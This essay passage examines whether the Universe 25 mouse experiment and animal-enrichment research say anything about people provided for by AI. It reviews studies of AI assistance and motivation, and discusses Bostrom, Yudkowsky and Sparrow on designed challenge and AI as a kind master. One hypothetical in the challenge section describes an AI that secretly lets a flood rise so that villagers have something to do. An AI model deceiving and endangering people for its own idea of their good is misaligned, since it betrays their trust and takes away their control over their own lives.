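In the wild, young mice that find no place in a colony leave it, but here they could not. Males that failed to win a territory gathered in the middle of the floor and attacked one another, while males that had territories gradually stopped defending them. Nursing females then had to guard their own nests, and some began to wound their young, drive them out too early or abandon them.

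Mice that grew up this way hardly bred. Calhoun called the males "beautiful ones" because they did little except eat, drink, sleep and groom, and so had no scars. In a film that the National Library of Medicine (2017) describes, he says they had never learned to fight or to court. In a smaller pen he ran at the same time, only 18% of 148 young females had conceived by about 11 months of age, when most would normally have had at least five litters.

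*Death Squared* projected that the last male would die in May 1973. *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (Gwizdałła and Duś, 2026) reports that the final population was 23 females and four males, none younger than 987 days. Female mice stop breeding at about 560 days, so extinction was by then inevitable.

Calhoun saw no logical reason why the same could not happen to people. *Is Silicon Valley Building Universe 25?* turns the colony into a warning about AI, with refrigerators that order our food and phones that bring us whatever we want. But it gets some of the experiment wrong. It says the mice had no competition, although they fought bitterly over territory, and it describes the vain, well-groomed males as dominant, although they avoided every contest. It also traces the decline to a corner of the pen where births fell, but that corner produced few young when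 the colony was growing fastest.

### Was abundance the cause?

The mice had unlimited food and ready-made shelter from the first day, and for about 300 days they flourished. The provisions stayed the same after that, but the population grew to a peak of about 330 mice for every square metre of floor, although many were in boxes on the walls. The experiment also had no comparison colony in which mice had to work for their food, so it cannot show that having everything provided did any harm.

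The mice also had things to do. They could climb, carry paper, choose among nest boxes and defend territories. If anything, the young males faced a challenge that most of them could not master.

Calhoun's own explanation was that too many mice survived for the number of social roles available. This is the best reason to see a parallel with AI, which might also leave people without roles. But the mice lost their roles by fighting older mice in a box they couldn't leave, and many had been wounded or rejected by their mothers. AI could take over someone's job without anything like that happening to her.

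Crowding without an exit is a simpler explanation, but it does not explain all the results. When Calhoun's colleague Halsey Marsden moved small groups of mice from the crowded populations into empty pens, they hardly bred, even with partners raised in uncrowded conditions. The lasting damage may have come from their upbringing, but an infection that made mice sterile would have had the same effect. Tests for bacteria such as salmonella found nothing, which does not rule out other infections.

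A genetic fault is also possible, since the whole colony descended from eight mice of one laboratory strain. It seems less likely, though, because such strains are already so inbred that further inbreeding changes little, and harmful new mutations had only a few years to build up. Researchers could have tested these explanations by giving pups from the colony to healthy foster mothers elsewhere. Upbringing would be the likely cause if the pups grew up normal, but not if they were sterile or made the other mice sterile.

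Similar experiments turned out differently. For a 1966 thesis, Kessler started two populations with 16 pairs of mice from four strains. The populations became even more crowded, with less than 20 square centimetres per mouse, but their numbers stayed stable. Many infants died and some adults behaved abnormally, but the mice were generally healthy and could breed normally when given more space. Hammock (1971) used another strain, and the population in the main experiment stopped growing at a low density. It recovered whenever the experimenter removed some of the mice. All these populations had plenty of food, and none collapsed.

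Even the published numbers for Universe 25 are hard to reconcile. Calhoun wrote that the colony at first doubled every 55 days. But it grew from eight mice to 620 between day 104 and day 315, which means it doubled about every 34 days. Gwizdałła and Duś noticed this when they simulated the colony. They had to guess many values that Calhoun left out, and their simulated colonies varied widely. Some died out early, and only a few dozen of several thousand runs came close to the reported numbers at day 315. The simulation can't show what ruined the real colony, but the variation matters because Calhoun ran Universe 25 only once.

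So Universe 25 is poor evidence for the weak claim and hardly better for the strong one. A zoo or laboratory study in which some animals had more control than others is better evidence about people and AI, because nobody varied control in Universe 25.

### From animals to people in four premises

Without the mice, the argument from animals to people needs something like these premises:

1. Well-kept captive animals do better when they also have control and challenges they can master.
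2. They do better because of the control and challenge, rather than because of better shelter, company or novelty.
3. People have the same need.
4. People provided for by AI would lack control and challenge, much as captive animals do.

The weak claim follows if all four are true. They can each be plausible and still make a shaky argument together. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, assuming the ones before it, should give the whole set a probability of only:

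0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The 41% figure is the chance that this argument establishes the weak claim, not the chance that it is true, since the claim could be true for other reasons.

**Do well-kept animals benefit from control?** Much of the evidence comes from poorly kept animals, such as rodents and mink in bare cages. A person whose every need AI met would be more like the marmosets that had good cages and were also given a light switch. Few experiments have given control to animals that were already well kept.

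Farm animals live in poor conditions largely because better ones would cost their owners money. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligent AI would have no such reason to treat people badly, because it would not be keeping them for their meat or labour. If that is right, the worst animal housing is a particularly bad guide to life under AI. An AI that did not care about people might still neglect them, but then it would not be meeting their needs.

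Yoked experiments support the idea that control itself helps animals, but few of them involve pleasant events. There is more evidence that animals benefit from the learning and success in a challenge than from the effort, and many animals preferred free food to food they had to earn.

**Do people share the need?** Control affects how animals as distantly related as flies and monkeys cope with harm, so it probably affects people too. But in the shock experiments, control usually protected male rats and not females, so the results may not extend to people.

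Parrot species with larger brains for their size develop more repetitive behaviour in captivity, which gives some support to the argument that complicated creatures need challenge more than simple ones. But complicated creatures also have more ways to amuse themselves, as a prisoner can by composing a poem in an empty cell.

Direct evidence from people matters more here than any comparison with parrots. For example, refugees given a job did better than refugees given the same money without one. The more we rely on studies like that, the less the argument depends on the animal evidence. Animal studies are mainly useful for showing effects that researchers could not ethically produce in people, and some of the brain mechanisms behind those effects.

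The weakest premise is that people provided for by AI would be like captive animals. Unless the AI stopped them, people could do things a caged mink can't, such as leave, explain what is wrong, agree the rules of a game with their neighbours, or decide to spend ten years writing a history.

An AI that granted requests would increase people's control in one sense, because they could reliably get what they wanted by asking. Suppose Rosa tells her AI that she wants to live by the sea, and it finds her a house there. She has far more control than a marmoset with a light switch, or than most people alive today. She is like a lottery winner, and lottery winners seem to do well. If the AI instead decided where she should live and what she should do each morning, she would be like Florence, the horse whose ranger plans her day.

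So "provided for by AI" covers at least two very different lives. Rosa might lack challenge, if the AI does everything difficult for her, and a say in how the AI behaves. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about challenge. Among the 10,131 work tasks it analysed, those most exposed to AI tended to involve creativity and a lot of individual agency, while tasks that relied on empathy or being there in person seemed less exposed. But exposure means only that AI could help with a task, and nobody would stop Rosa doing creative work at home.

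The strong claim also depends on the premise that only real power and real stakes can meet the need for agency, and that people decline without them. No animal experiment comes close to testing this. The animals controlled food, light and shocks, but none could influence how the laboratory treated animals in general. Captive animals decline in bad housing, but it would be a new finding if an animal kept its comforts, companions and puzzles and declined only because it had no real power.

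### What AI help does to motivation

People already use AI that does the hard part of a task, so researchers can at least study small losses of challenge and control. Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which more than 3,500 people wrote emails, Facebook posts and performance reviews or thought up ideas, with or without AI. According to their summary, *Research*, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, AI improved the work. But when people who had used it moved on to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same in people who never had AI.

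Fortune (2025) reported this as a major blow to workers' desire to do tasks without AI. The findings about control are more relevant to people with AI providers. Working with AI reduced people's sense of control. When they went back to working alone, their sense of control returned, but they became more bored. If a lack of control had caused the boredom, it should have eased at that point.

The second task may have felt tedious only because it followed an easy one. Losing the AI resembles having a keeper take enrichment away, and it provides little evidence about people who always have AI.

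Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied whether people keep trying after they lose AI help. In their first experiment, 354 people worked on fractions, some with an AI assistant that already had every answer. After 12 problems the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

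The comparison was slightly unfair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but not those in the AI group who had copied its answers. The researchers fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the other group 77%. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

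In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst afterwards, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about fractions to begin with. They had little reason to care, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. The experiments show that brief help can leave people worse at a task when the help stops, but they did not measure whether anyone was less happy.

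Hosanagar and Ahn looked at satisfaction directly. Their 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three ways of working with the AI:

- the AI did everything, and the student could only approve or reject the results;
- the student supplied the idea and outline, and the AI wrote and edited the text;
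- the student and the AI worked together throughout.

All three groups took about the same time. Students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied with the AI's help than the others and expressed less pride in their stories. Their rating of how much flexibility they had fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, on a seven-point scale, though this change did not differ significantly from those in the other groups. These students were also told not to offer ideas, a restriction few people using a chatbot at home would accept.

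The students who only approved the AI's work also ended up with worse stories than those who worked with the AI throughout, which may be why they were less proud of them. A yoked version of the experiment could help test this. Each student who only approved the AI's work would receive a story as good as one that a partner had written with the AI, and the researchers would compare how the two felt about their stories.

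Other experiments suggest that feeling in control of a piece of work is different from feeling that it is one's own. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people using AI for an analytical task felt they had about as much say over decisions as people without it, but felt less ownership of the result. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared two types of AI support for people writing about gratitude. The type of support had no detectable effect on how much control they felt, but it did affect how much they felt the text was theirs rather than the AI's. An AI provider could therefore leave people in charge of their decisions and still weaken their feeling that the work is their own.

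AI can also increase motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes an eight-week study in which AI language tools made Chinese university students more motivated, partly by giving them a greater sense of control. In another study, Iranian students who learned English with ChatGPT's help were more motivated than those who learned without it. These programmes lasted much longer than it takes to solve a few fraction problems, and they used AI to teach.

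Heavy AI use outside experiments looks less healthy. *Validating the AIM–N* found that students who used AI more often were more likely to think their coursework was pointless, though they did not seem to value learning any less. That may only be because students who already found the work pointless handed more of it to AI.

These studies are weak evidence about a whole life under AI. The fraction experiments took about 15 minutes and the writing sessions less than two hours, and most participants were doing something a researcher had chosen for them. Someone bored by an email she has to write may still happily spend the afternoon in the garden. Researchers could learn more by giving some households an assistant that does whatever they ask and others one that also teaches them to do things themselves, then following both groups for several years. Even then, the participants would differ from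 people provided for by AI, because they would still have jobs, bills and neighbours who needed them.

### Could AI supply the challenge?

Keepers who worry that an animal is bored give it a puzzle, such as the boxes and bolts given to capuchins like Tilly. An AI could do the same for people, and would probably do it better, because it could ask Rosa what she enjoyed, notice when she was losing interest, and set the next problem just beyond her current skill.

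In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines such a world, where technology is so advanced that people lose the practical reasons for most of what they do, including in their free time. There would be little point in exercising to stay healthy if a pill worked better. His main answer is artificial purpose. People can adopt a goal for the sake of the activity it makes possible, and choose one they can achieve only by their own efforts. If Rosa's goal is to climb a cliff without help, no machine can achieve it for her.

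Bostrom also thinks some purposes might remain without anyone having to invent them. A daughter may want her father to make the speech at her wedding, even though an AI would write a funnier one. Technology could remove the feeling of boredom, but it's an open question whether a person's life would still be boring in a way they no longer noticed. The same question applies to the contented pig in her stall.

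Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, addressed similar questions in a series of posts on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009. He thinks a good future would contain better challenges, rather than none. But he doubts that an AI should arrange people's lives for them, even if those lives were happy. In *Free to Optimize* he prefers a world with good background rules in which people steer their own lives. In *Amputation of Destiny* he worries that if far greater minds made all the decisions that mattered, as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people would lose something important that a puzzle from the AI would not restore.

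People often find a challenge satisfying even when they know it was designed. Crossword solvers know that the setter has the answers, and marathon runners know that they could cover the distance by bus. People kept playing chess after computers became better at it than any human. But chess players also have other people who need them, so their enjoyment does not show that games would be enough for people whom nobody needed.

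Usefulness is harder to design. Suppose the people of a village spend a night stacking sandbags against a flood, then discover that an AI could have stopped the water but let it rise to give them something to do. They would have had exercise, company and a challenge they could master, but most would feel cheated. If the AI had announced a sandbag-stacking competition instead, they could have enjoyed it as a competition, but they would not have saved the village. If the AI had kept its secret, their happiness would have depended on being deceived.

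Animal evidence can't settle this, because Tilly probably doesn't know that her keepers made the box for her benefit. Two human studies suggest that people may want a reason for their efforts, but that it need not be a very good one. The refugees may have benefited partly because they believed their work was useful, whereas the students needed only the offer of a different sweet to take a walk, though they had just 15 minutes to fill.

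A direct test would give three groups the same sorting task for several weeks. Researchers would tell one group that a hospital needed the results, another that a computer had already finished the job, and the third that the task was a puzzle made for their enjoyment. If the third group did as well as the first, knowing that a challenge was designed for them would matter less to people than critics fear. A hospital should actually use the results, so that the first group isn't deceived.

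Help that is always available may cause more trouble than design. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argues that an extra option can make someone worse off even if she is free to refuse it. A climber can ignore a lift on the far side of the mountain more easily than a voice in her ear that offers to carry her. When Liu and colleagues gave some people an AI to use on fraction problems, 61% of them mainly asked it for the answers. People might therefore want to tell an AI in advance to refuse some kinds of help. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) tests a mild version of this, in which people unlock AI writing help by engaging with the task first, and measures their self-reported frustration and sense of control. People who chose such a lock would be exercising control, but those who had one imposed on them could feel treated like children.

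### The pets of kind owners

A philosophical objection would remain even if an AI gave people every challenge they could want. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that we should not want to be pets, however kind our owners, because they would still be our masters.

The argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to consider the other's interests or opinions, whether or not it ever does so. Suppose Rosa's AI has agreed to everything she has asked for in 40 years, but could have refused at any time without her being able to do anything about it. In Sparrow's view, she has been unfree the whole time.

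Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge it and, if necessary, stop it. On this view, even a friendly AI would have to meet that condition, though its power might not seem arbitrary because it would interfere only in people's interests. People probably could not overthrow a superintelligence as they can a government.

Sparrow also argues that people would not be free even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, because it still could if it wanted to. For people to be free, the AI would have to be unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and adds that making its motives permanent might also make permanent a mistaken idea of people's interests.

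Sparrow's central argument doesn't depend on how animals or people feel, because a happy pet is no freer than a miserable one. Sparrow does predict that people would try to please the AI, might live in fear of it and would find it harder to make plans. Researchers could in principle test those predictions, but the argument would stand even if all of them were false. It therefore doesn't support the claim that people under AI would be unhappy without challenge, or that they would decline.

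Sparrow's argument depends entirely on the idea that power can make someone unfree even if nobody uses it. Schmidt found it hard to see why an animal should care about unused power. People have more reason to care, because they can understand their position and worry about what might happen. But if only the worry matters, a trustworthy AI could remove it, and Sparrow would then have to argue that being unfree is bad even for people who have nothing to fear.

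The comparison with physics in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* does not answer Sparrow, because an AI, unlike gravity, could decide to treat Rosa differently. It is a better reply to the view that an AI takes over people's actions merely by carrying them out, whereas Sparrow is concerned with who could stop those actions. Sparrow does allow that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise what they would be giving up.
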